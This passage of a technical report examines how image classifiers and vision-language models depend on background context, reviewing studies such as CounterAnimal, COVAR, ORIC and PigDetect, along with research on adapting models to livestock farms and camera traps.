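There were good reasons to expect a model trained on web-scale data to stay accurate in unfamiliar settings. A larger training set should contain more hogs in barns, and captions sometimes mention the setting, which might help the model tell the animal from its surroundings. CLIP models also did much better than ImageNet models on altered versions of ImageNet's test set. But researchers had mostly designed those versions around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and CLIP's training data may include some of the same images.

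Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, examined whether training on captions offers any protection by itself. They analysed a simplified CLIP with this loss, plus a penalty on large weights:

(1 / 2n(n − 1)) × Σ [(sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵢ) + (sⱼᵢ − sᵢᵢ)], summed over all i ≠ j

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and n is the number of pairs. The loss falls when matching pairs become more similar than mismatched ones. If most captions that mention hogs come with pictures that include grass, grass helps identify the right captions, and training links grass to the word "hog".

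They proved that this can cause large errors when there are two classes and the background almost always matches the class in training. Let the object's signal have an average strength of 1 and a spread of σₒ, and the background's signal an average strength of m and a spread of σ_b. If m is at least (σₒ² + 2)/2, accuracy on images with the wrong background is at most about Φ(κ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value and

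κ = (σₒ² + 2 − 2m) / √((1 + σₒ²)²σₒ² + (2m − 1)²σ_b²)

With σₒ = 1, m = 2 and σ_b = 0.5, κ is −0.4, so accuracy is at most about 34%, compared with at least about 98% on images with the usual background. The theorem covers only linear networks and backgrounds with a stronger signal than the object, so it doesn't prove that real CLIP models must fail in this way.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with real CLIP models, which they fine-tuned on pictures of nine classes. Most pictures had a background colour typical of their class. Some captions named only the object, while others also named the background colour. When the colours changed in the test, neither kind of caption made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary supervised training did.

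### CounterAnimal

To measure the problem in natural photographs, Wang and colleagues built a test, CounterAnimal. They chose animal names from ImageNet's classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a website where people share observations of nature. They removed pictures that were mislabelled or damaged, that showed several kinds of animal, or in which the animal was small or largely hidden. They labelled each remaining picture's background by hand as one of 14 types, such as grass, snow, water, road or indoor.

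In the last step, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model with a small image network, ViT-B/32, trained on the LAION-400M collection. They kept a class if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

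The table shows the average accuracy over the 45 classes for some of the models tested, each choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. In names such as ViT-B/32, the letter shows the network's size (B for base, L for large) and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it cuts the image into. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how many times lower the odds of a correct answer were on hard pictures.

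| Image network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 3.5 times |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 2.7 times |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 2.2 times |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 2.5 times |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 times |
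| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 times |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 times |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 times |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.9 times |

Accuracy on the hard pictures was lower for all 21 CLIP models in the main results, by 9.4 to 30.2 points, and for the 15 ImageNet models, by 7.7 to 20.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the associations in this test, contrary to the usual finding.

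They also conclude that larger models depend less on the background. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap was 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 and 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. More data alone reduced the gap only slightly. Replacing LAION-400M with LAION-2B, about five times larger, narrowed it by only 1.6 points for ViT-L/14. Models trained on DataComp and DFN, whose image-text pairs were strictly filtered, had much smaller gaps.

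These improvements are less impressive when measured by odds. The model trained on DFN had a smaller gap than the one trained on LAION-2B, but a hard background cut the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for both. The advantage of ImageNet models also shrinks. Excluding the model used to choose the groups, the odds fell by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8 for CLIP models and 1.9 to 2.3 for ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions held after accounting for each model's general accuracy, but the differences in effect size are modest.

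### A test built from one model's mistakes

The comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models has a more basic problem. The hard groups contain the pictures on which one CLIP model did badly, and other CLIP models probably share its weaknesses because they were trained in the same way on similar data.

The model used to choose the groups has the largest gap. Changing either its training data or its network, but not both, makes the gap 6 to 13 points smaller. The ranking might well have been different if the groups had been chosen using an ImageNet model. Wang and colleagues deliberately used a CLIP model to reveal associations in CLIP's data that older tests had missed. Those older tests had the opposite bias, so neither kind of test shows which type of model depends less on the background in general.

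Choosing the backgrounds with the highest and lowest measured accuracy also inflates the gap, because some of the difference between them is chance. If a class had 150 photographs on each of four backgrounds, and a model's true accuracy were 60% on all of them, its highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about 8 points on average, enough for the class to enter the test. Some of this difference would carry over to other models, since pictures that one model gets wrong are often difficult for others too. Chance can't explain an average gap of 30 points, but it could account for a substantial part of a gap of 10.

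The selection rule also doesn't require the hard backgrounds to be rare. An earlier version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, called the two groups "common" and "counter", and described the counter group as animals on unusual backgrounds. But for scorpions, the easy background was indoors and the hard one was outdoors. That may reflect where people photograph scorpions, or some other feature of the pictures, such as how close the camera was.

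### How much of the gap comes from the background?

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the background from pictures to test whether it caused the whole gap in accuracy between the easy and hard animals. They used a program that divides a picture into separate objects, kept the region containing the animal, replaced everything else with grey, and cropped and enlarged the result. The gap for a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 network fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, which suggests that the background caused only part of it.

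To find the animal, they chose the region that gave the correct class the highest probability. This requires the correct label, so it wouldn't work on unlabeled images, but it is a reasonable way to find out what causes the errors. Another method that didn't use the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points.

Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the hard pictures may be inherently harder to classify, by about 8 to 10 points. Removing the background leaves the effects of lighting on the animal and of poses that are more common in one setting. Cropping also makes small and large animals more similar in size, so the background may have caused less than the 6.5 points that disappeared.

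The reduction was smaller with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes both the picture and a map of which region to focus on. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But this is a weaker test of the background's role, because AlphaCLIP still receives everything outside the marked region.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to the background. They grouped similar patches of each picture into clusters, then hid one cluster at a time from CLIP's image network. They measured a cluster's importance by how much hiding it reduced the similarity between the picture and the class CLIP had chosen, divided by the total reduction over all clusters. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions overlapped more with the background than with the object.

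CLIP with a ViT-B/16 network misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove 6.23% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.26% on hard ones. That is about 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so these errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Agarwal and colleagues found that most errors were confusions between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs. They also note that flamingos have different poses in the easy pictures, taken on water, than in the hard ones, taken against the sky.

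Their method probably misses some of the background's influence. Suppose, in an invented example, that a jaguar adds 0.20 to the similarity scores for both "jaguar" and "cheetah", and the grass behind it adds another 0.01 to "cheetah" alone. Hiding the jaguar would lower the "cheetah" score twenty times as much as hiding the grass, so the method would attribute the error to the animal. But the animal raised both scores equally, so the grass decided the answer. A weak clue from the background can matter most when the animals being confused look alike.

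The two analyses used different networks and different methods, so their estimates don't have to agree. Together they suggest that the background accounts for between a tenth and two-fifths of the CounterAnimal gap. The true share could fall outside this range, but a CounterAnimal score clearly reflects more than dependence on the background.

### COVAR's edited pictures

Agarwal and colleagues built a second test, COVAR, that varies the background and other factors separately. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives, and used an AI image editor to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They made 11 more versions of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures by changing the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation, or by cropping the image.

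CLIP with ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

This figure comes from a comparison with unedited photographs, so unlike the background gap in ImageNet-9, it includes any harm caused by the editing itself. A locomotive in a kitchen is also a more extreme test than a polar bear on grass, and the kitchen may contain other objects that CLIP could correctly name.

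Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP variants. The table gives results for seven of them, first on the pictures with new backgrounds and then on versions that show the object at different, mostly smaller, sizes. SigLIP 2 is a similar model from Google, trained on the WebLI dataset.

| Image network | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of errors driven by background | Accuracy, changed scale | Share of errors driven by background |
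|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 32.6% | 30.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |
| ViT-H/14 (378-pixel images) | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

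Changing the scale lowered accuracy by another 25 to 32 points across the 18 models and roughly doubled the typical share of errors driven by the background, from about 16% to 34%. For the most accurate model, ViT-H/14, background-driven errors rose from about 5.5% of all pictures to 18.5%. This agrees with Fatima and colleagues' finding that a new background does more harm to an ImageNet model when the object is small.

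Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy nearly as much but barely affected the share of errors caused by the background. An animal seen from an unusual angle can therefore be hard to recognise even if CLIP bases its prediction on the animal itself.

In these results, neither larger models nor filtered data consistently reduced dependence on the background. ViT-bigG/14 was more accurate than ViT-L/14 with the same training data, but the background caused about the same share of its errors. Agarwal and colleagues write that models trained on curated data such as DataComp depend less on the background. In their results, ViT-L/14 depended on it slightly less when trained on DataComp than on LAION-2B, but ViT-B/32 depended on it more when trained on DataComp than on OpenAI's data. Smaller patches seem to help more. When models trained on DataComp were tested with changed scales, the background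 caused 30.5% of errors for ViT-B/16 and 50.7% for ViT-B/32, which has larger patches.

These shares all come from the same clustering method, so they probably leave out cases where the background changed the model's choice between two similar classes.

### Chat models and unexpected objects

A chat model that accepts images usually connects an image network, often one trained like CLIP, to a language model. The language model has also learned from text which things tend to occur together. A misleading setting can make the chat model miss an object that doesn't fit the scene or report one that fits but isn't there.

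Wang and colleagues tested two early chat models on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per picture. MiniGPT-4 fell from 48.0% on easy pictures to 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5 from 40.1% to 30.1%. Their smaller gaps are weak evidence that they depend less on the background, because both models did badly even on easy pictures. The paper lists the same scores for CLIP with 20 options as with 1,000, presumably by mistake, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison with CLIP.

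In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) looked at both kinds of error in newer models. They began with 50 yes-or-no questions from POPE, an existing test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture. They kept the pictures and correct answers but asked about different objects. For a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle, which was also present but fitted the scene less well. For a field with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, which was also absent but more plausible.

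GPT-5's macro F1 score fell from 100 to 60.8, and the scores of three open models (Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B) fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58. Guessing would score about 50. These drops are far larger than the margin of error, which is around 14 points with 50 questions.

A distant vehicle may be harder to see than a bat in the foreground. So for objects that were present, it isn't quite right to argue, as Li and colleagues do, that the pictures can't have become harder to see, because they were the same pictures. The questions about absent objects avoid this problem, but a model might answer "yes" to "sheep" because it mistakes the cow for one, even if the field has no influence.

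The full test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 pictures from COCO. To find unexpected objects, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 predict whether a particular smaller object would be in a picture, given only the names of the larger objects. If GPT-5 predicted that it wouldn't be, the smaller object became a candidate for a question. To find plausible but absent objects, they used CLIP to find the most similar other picture, then chose the objects missing from the original whose names best matched the similar one. Of 300 questions checked by hand, 2% had errors.

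Li and colleagues tested 18 chat models and two object detectors. The table shows how often some of them missed an object that was there or reported one that wasn't.

| Model | Missed a present object | Reported an absent object | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 11–13% | 78.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% | 76.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% | 74.8 |
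| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% | 74.4 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 8.3% | 44.9% | 72.5 |

(The published figures for GPT-5 are slightly inconsistent, so the table gives a range.)

Models with similar overall scores can make quite different mistakes. GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the unexpected objects but seldom reported one that wasn't there, while Janus-Pro-7B missed fewer but reported more that were absent. At the extreme, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question, so it never reported an absent object.

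The unexpected objects were smaller than average by design, which could by itself cause many misses. Li and colleagues therefore compared ORIC-Bench with POPE for objects of similar size. GPT-5 found a smaller share of objects in ORIC-Bench than in POPE at every size: 67.9% versus 78.2% of small objects, 71.7% versus 88.5% of medium ones, and 84.3% versus 94.3% of large ones. Size clearly matters, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

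As with CounterAnimal, the selection method makes some comparisons unfair. GPT-5 helped choose objects that it would predict to be unlikely in a scene, so the test may be especially hard for GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-8B's narrow lead is therefore weak evidence that it handles unusual scenes better.

Reinforcement learning on 600 such questions, from separate pictures, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro F1 from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the improvement came from the model reporting absent objects less often, with that rate falling from 15.3% to 10.2%. The rate of missed objects fell by 1.4 points.

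### Objects suggested by the background

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether a background can make a model detect an object that isn't there. It describes three sets of pictures without the object. In the first, the researchers masked the object out. In the second, they also filled the masked area with an AI tool. The third contained pictures that never had the object but showed things that often appear with it.

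Before corrective training, the model reported the missing object in 61.2%, 64.8% and 56.0% of these pictures respectively. The third figure is the most convincing because a mask can leave the object's outline visible and a filled hole can leave traces. The paper doesn't specify which model produced these results.

Without a rate for pictures with neither the object nor its usual surroundings, it's hard to tell from these rates how much the surroundings add to a general tendency to answer "yes". The uncorrected models' scores also look unusually low. Qwen3-VL-8B has an F1 of 79.4 on a version of POPE in this paper, compared with 98.0 on the 50 POPE questions that Li and colleagues used. The questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that differences in wording or scoring may have made the uncorrected models look worse.

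The same researchers also tested three models on pictures sorted into four groups by whether the object and its usual surroundings were present. Accuracy on the worst group was 32.0% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 46.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 47.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. On Causal-HalBench, a separate test with altered pictures, the three models reported objects that weren't there in 12.9%, 7.4% and 11.6% of cases. How often models make such errors therefore depends heavily on the pictures and questions. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the three, did best on the first test but not on the second.

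### Newer commercial models and farm animals

These results cover few of the newest commercial models. The only closed model in ORIC's main results is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the 2026 experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger and newer systems may make fewer such errors, but the scores above can't show how many fewer.

The experiments also weren't designed to compare farmed animals in barns with the same species on pasture. CounterAnimal's pictures come from a nature observation site and don't include hogs. ORIC-Bench uses COCO, whose labelled objects include cows, sheep and horses but not pigs or chickens. A farm test for a chat model would also need questions about animals that aren't in the picture, so that a model that reports pigs in every barn would be marked wrong when there are none.

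## How far do training images from the new setting close the gap?

Detectors trained on pictures from many barns can find nearly all the pigs in a barn that wasn't in the training set. No one seems to have measured how far such pictures close the gap in naming farm animals, because livestock researchers mostly work on other tasks and rarely compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar farms.

To narrow the gap, developers photograph animals where the model will work, label the pictures, and either retrain the model with them included or fine-tune it on them. Hagendorff and colleagues mention, as an exception to their own argument, that some image recognition systems are meant specifically for factory farms and that their developers train them on pictures from such farms.

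The earlier hog example shows why training images from the new setting should help. Suppose its dataset has 1,000 hogs, 50 of them indoors, and 1,000 pictures of other classes, 700 of them indoors. A weak view of a hog then gave a probability of 94% on grass but only 26% indoors. Adding 900 pictures of indoor hogs raises the indoor odds to 5 × 950/700 = 6.8, a probability of 87%, and leaves the probability on grass at 94%. The difference between the settings shrinks from 68 points to 7. But because all the new pictures show hogs, the classifier also becomes more likely to label any vaguely pig-like shape indoors as a hog. To avoid that, the developer needs indoor pictures of other animals too.

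### Finding pigs in an unfamiliar barn

Livestock cameras usually film places where the species is already known. *Validating Foundation Models for Automated Cattle Detection* lists the remaining tasks: finding the animals in each frame (detection), following them from frame to frame (tracking), recognising individuals in another camera's view (re-identification) and analysing their behaviour. A good score on one task is weak evidence of a good score on the others. In *Assessing the reliability of camera-based identification, activity monitoring, and location*, Toulemonde, Madouasse and colleagues (2026) tested a camera system on dairy farms. It detected 90.6 to 99.6% of the cows but correctly identified only 69.1 to 78.1% of them as individuals.

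The best evidence on unfamiliar barns comes from PigDetect, a collection of 2,931 images from 31 pens that Henrich, Post and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions*. They trained detectors on 2,431 images from 30 pens, used 250 more from the same pens to choose the best version of each, and tested them on 250 images from a barn that appeared in neither set.

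Their score is average precision. A detector assigns a confidence to every box it draws. Ranking the boxes from most to least confident gives, at each point in the list, a precision (the share of boxes so far that match a pig) and a recall (the share of pigs found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A box matches a pig if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. By this measure, the strongest detector, Co-DINO, scored 98.7 out of 100 in the unfamiliar barn, and the weakest, a small version of YOLOX, scored 97.4. On a stricter version that also rewards exact placement of the boxes, they scored 85.5 and 78.9.

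These scores are high for a test in which 120 of the 250 images were included because an earlier detector had made severe errors on them. But the benchmark results cover only one barn, an unfamiliar one. Without results from a familiar barn, we can't calculate a context gap, and as with iWildCam, the scores could depend heavily on which new place is tested. The researchers also left out some pictures that people could not label reliably, such as those of heavily piled pigs. "Pig" is the only class, so a PigDetect model can't mistake a pig for a sheep, the kind of error counted in the hen and pig experiment.

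The same researchers' tracking experiments do include both familiar and unfamiliar pens. The table gives HOTA scores, which combine how well a tracker finds the pigs with how well it tells them apart over time.

| Tracker | Familiar pens | Unfamiliar pen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-SORT with Co-DINO | 87.9 | 84.9 | 3.0 |
| MOTRv2 | 88.2 | 81.1 | 7.1 |
| MOTIP | 86.5 | 79.0 | 7.5 |

The differences may understate how much worse tracking gets in an unfamiliar pen. Henrich and colleagues deliberately chose 25 difficult videos from the familiar pens, ten of them filmed at night, while the unfamiliar pen appears in one daytime video of two and a half minutes. Comparing the trackers is more informative. BoT-SORT links a pig's positions with hand-written rules about movement and appearance. The other two trackers learned to link them from videos of the training pens, and their performance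 fell more than twice as much as BoT-SORT's in the unfamiliar pen.

That video also allows a comparison of different training images on the same test. An earlier team trained a YOLOv8 detector on an older collection of at most 582 images from 18 pens, combined it with BoT-SORT, and scored 66.3. They then modified the detector and tracker, which raised the score to 75.6. Henrich and colleagues instead trained YOLOv8 on PigDetect, used ordinary BoT-SORT, and scored 81.2. Changing the training data therefore improved the score more than modifying the detector and tracker did. The reason is harder to identify, because PigDetect has more images, more pens and more difficult cases, and the researchers had also tuned the tracker on their own videos.

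### Scores from familiar farms

Outside PigDetect, comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar farms are scarce. According to *StaticPigDetv2*, pig detectors often perform well only in barns like those in their training images, and can do much worse when the background, fittings, light or camera angle changes. Many published scores come from tests in familiar conditions. *Vision-Based Detection of Estrus-Related Interaction Behavior in Hanwoo Cattle* uses recordings from one commercial farm. The researchers split them frame by frame, so frames from the same recording could end up in both training and testing. They acknowledge that this does not test the model across farms.

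Dividing data by frame or image can also put the same animal in both the training and test data. *Evaluating transfer learning strategies for improving dairy cattle body weight prediction* (2026), which examines whether data from larger farms help to predict the weight of cows on a small one, avoids this by testing only on cows absent from the training data. But this does not test for changes over time. In *BoviShift*, Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah (2026) assembled pictures of 2,657 cattle from a marketplace over six consecutive years, so researchers could train on earlier years and test on later ones.

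In *Video-Based Detection of Dairy Cow Hoof-Slipping Behaviour*, researchers tested their method on a second Chinese farm with a different floor and different cameras. They first used images from that farm to retrain the part of the method that locates the hooves. They note that this tests whether the method works after retraining, not whether the original model transfers.

For poultry, no study seems to have trained a model on some farms and tested it on others. *The Posture Detection Method of Caged Chickens Based on Computer Vision* reports the nearest result, for a method of detecting broilers lying down. Its precision was 97.8% in one house and 79.5% in another, with recall of 80 to 81% in both. The two houses held different types of broiler, so the 18-point difference in precision could come from the birds as well as the building.

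For *What's Under the Skin?* (2026), researchers measuring the body condition of sows collected 319 examples at two farms. Models trained on one farm did badly on a test set drawn from both. Training on one farm and testing only on the other would have been a cleaner test, but there were only 26 test examples from one farm and 53 from the other. The researchers judged that results from so few examples would depend mostly on chance and that a credible test needs a third farm.

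### More images or more sites?

One public pig collection has 113,379 labelled images, all of a single pen in daytime. Images this similar soon become repetitive. Henrich and colleagues trained YOLOX on random samples of their own, much more varied images. Average precision in the unfamiliar barn rose by about one point when the sample grew from 100 to 200 images, but hardly changed between 1,400 and 2,200.

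Choosing difficult images helped more. Average precision was 97.2 after training with 400 images on which an earlier detector had made severe errors, compared with 95.9 for 400 random images and 96.9 for 1,000 random ones. The advantage is probably smaller in everyday use, because the researchers picked nearly half of the test images the same way. They also used the test scores to decide when to stop training, so all the scores in this experiment are somewhat inflated.

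Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, found a similar plateau with wild animals. Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune, a French consortium's classifier for European wildlife, on up to 42,719 cropped pictures in 28 British classes, then tested it on 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a volunteer camera-trap project. Accuracy was 88.7% with a random tenth of the crops (about 150 per class on average) and 87.9% with all of them, a difference within the variation between training runs.

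More pictures from the training sites also did nothing to close the remaining gap. Macro F1 was about 99 on unused pictures from those sites and 84 on the volunteers' photographs, whatever the size of the training set. (The comparison is rough because the second test has only half the classes.)

Fergus concludes that further labelling is most useful when it covers new sites, new conditions and species that are easy to confuse. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. A random tenth of a collection still includes pictures from many of its sites, so both experiments varied the number of images far more than the number of places. Beery and colleagues varied the number of training cameras and saw little benefit beyond two, though they had only ten. A direct test would train each model on the same number of images, say 2,400, taken from one, five or thirty barns, and test every model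 in the same unfamiliar barns.

### How many labels does a new site need?

The figure of 150 pictures per class applies to a model already trained on a large collection of European camera-trap images. Fergus describes a less encouraging older study, in which Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on 47,279 Canadian camera-trap images. Recall was low and erratic for species with fewer than 500 pictures, and the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. Fergus thinks the newer model's ability to cope with new places comes mostly from its earlier training, and that the local pictures mainly teach it which names to use.

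The comparison with two general models supports this. One is SpeciesNet, Google's classifier, which was trained on more than 65 million images and has over 2,000 labels. The other is the current version of DeepFaune, without British fine-tuning. In the table, the second column counts only the exact species as correct, while the third also accepts broader answers such as "squirrel". The last column gives the broader score on 1,850 photographs from volunteers who had no pictures in the training collection.

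| Model | Exact species | Broader labels | Broader labels, separate volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 (newer starting model) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

DeepFaune without British training recognised the animals about as well as the fine-tuned versions, but it has no separate labels for red and grey squirrels and names birds only in broad groups. SpeciesNet often fell back on a broad label such as "rabbit and hare family". Training on local images therefore produced many more labels specific enough to use, but did not clearly improve recognition. Fergus developed the two British models, so an independent test would be useful.

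Detectors may not need local training images to find animals. MegaDetector, which draws boxes around animals without naming them, found about 97% of the animals in the volunteers' photographs without further training, while a fine-tuned version of DeepFaune's detector found 84%. The comparison may have favoured MegaDetector, because an older version of it drafted the reference boxes, which people then corrected. MegaDetector also made false alarms, and with it as the first stage, DeepFaune-UK reported an animal in 29.7% of empty photographs.

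### Unlabelled and artificial pictures

Unlabelled pictures already account for much of the improvement, though these pictures are not from the new site. The newer starting model in the table builds on DINOv3, a network that Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. On the main test, switching to this model raised accuracy more than using ten times as many labelled crops did. But the advantage disappeared on the photographs from separate volunteers, and the two starting models also differed in image resolution and perhaps in labelled training data.

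Unlabelled pictures from a site may not be enough to show whether a general model will work well there. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tried to predict accuracy at 546 cameras from how confident BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, was in its answers. Confidence and accuracy were moderately related, but there were too many exceptions to predict one reliably from the other. Two simple methods for deciding when to retrain did about as well as guessing.

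A model can also reduce the work of labelling. For their tracking videos, Henrich and colleagues had a detector and a simple matching program draft the boxes, so annotators only had to correct mistakes. In active learning, the model helps choose which pictures people label. Fergus cites a study in which active learning matched the best existing accuracy on 3.2 million camera-trap images with as few as 14,100 labels.

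There is less evidence on artificial pictures. Henrich and colleagues trained YOLOX on artificial combinations of real images, some overlaid and others tiled together, but they used these combinations in every run of their experiment on the number of images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the combinations helped or whether they could replace pictures from a new barn.

### When fine-tuning makes a model worse

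A model fitted to one barn may have learned features specific to that barn. This does little harm while the camera stays in place, and *Artificial Intelligence—Assisted Monitoring of Water Usage for Cooling Cows* even recommends tailoring the system to each barn. But *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that systems for recognising individual cows fail when the camera changes.

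Fergus's squirrel results show how misleading a test at familiar sites can be. On held-out pictures from the training sites, DeepFaune-UK separated red from grey squirrels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99 for each. But it misclassified all three of the volunteers' photographs of a red squirrel as grey. The three came from one burst, so they amount to a single failure, but an automatic trap set for grey squirrels would have acted on that misclassification.

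Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate than it was before. Santamaria and colleagues' CLIP adapter, trained on animals from the Serengeti, did much worse on American animals than plain CLIP. Jeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning could even reduce accuracy at the camera that supplied the training images. They repeatedly fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next period, averaging accuracy over species so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. Fine-tuning lowered average accuracy across 20 cameras from 75.8% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell at every camera.

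Changes over time explain only part of this. Fine-tuning on labelled images from all periods at once still reduced accuracy at 214 of the 546 cameras. The researchers mainly blame the uneven mix of species, since the two most common ones made up about 71% of a typical camera's pictures.

Two changes together largely solved the problem. The first, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small additions to them. The second, balanced softmax, replaces the usual training loss with

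loss = −ln( n_y × exp(s_y) / Σ n_c × exp(s_c) )

where s_c is the model's score for species c, n_c is the number of training images of that species, and y is the correct species. Suppose a camera has recorded 900 deer and 100 foxes. If the model gives both the same score, the formula already assigns deer a probability of 90%. The model can therefore match the training frequencies without learning to score deer higher, and in use, without the counts, its scores favour neither.

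With both changes, average accuracy at the 20 cameras rose to 82.2%. At the six cameras where the general model had done worst, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 19 points on average, but at the six where that model had done best, accuracy fell by about 2 points. A farm where a general model already works well may therefore gain little from fine-tuning.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed another safeguard in 2022, which is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. Jeon and colleagues write it as

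θ(α) = αθ + (1 − α)θ′

where θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for the fine-tuned ones, and α for the share given to the original. If fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.8 to 1.2 and α is 0.25, the new weight is 1.1, so the model keeps three-quarters of the change. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the two. In a deep network, however, averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the answers, so someone has to test which value of α works.

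Jeon and colleagues tried this on top of their improved fine-tuning, along with two other corrections: raising the scores of species that were rare or absent in training, and going back to an earlier version of the model. At every camera where the fine-tuned model performed worse than the original, at least one of the three corrections recovered the loss.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as the researchers point out, they chose the settings that gave the best results on the test pictures. If the options include α = 1, which gives the original model, the best choice can't do worse than that model. A real user would have to choose α before seeing future pictures, and the researchers leave open how to do that. Their test also used later pictures from the same camera, so it doesn't show whether averaging preserves accuracy elsewhere. A developer adapting a model to one barn could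 check this by trying several values of α on labelled pictures from that barn and elsewhere.

### Getting pictures from farms

All of this depends on someone being able to take and share the pictures. *Computer Vision for Cattle Health and Welfare Monitoring*, a review of the field, attributes the shortage of labelled farm images to privacy concerns, the cost of collecting data and the small number of public datasets. Henrich and colleagues asked other pig researchers for data that their papers had described as available on request, but received no replies.

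Companies that work with farmers can get images from farms more easily than developers of general-purpose models or outside investigators, who also face ag-gag laws in some places. The farms that agree to cameras may also differ from those that refuse, so a model could pass a test on unfamiliar farms without being trained or tested on images from the darkest or most crowded barns.

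## Does replacing or removing backgrounds help?

Replacing or removing backgrounds can greatly improve accuracy on pictures with misleading surroundings. But the evidence comes mostly from artificial pictures of single objects, and nobody seems to have tested either approach on classifying farm animals. Both approaches work by editing pictures, so they appeal to developers who can't get photographs from farms. A developer can swap backgrounds during training, so that the setting no longer predicts the class, or hide the background each time the classifier is used.

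### Training on random backgrounds

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on several versions of ImageNet-9, their collection of objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of four ResNet-50 networks, each trained on a different set of pictures.

| Training pictures | Unedited test pictures | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Background only |
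|---|---|---|---|---|
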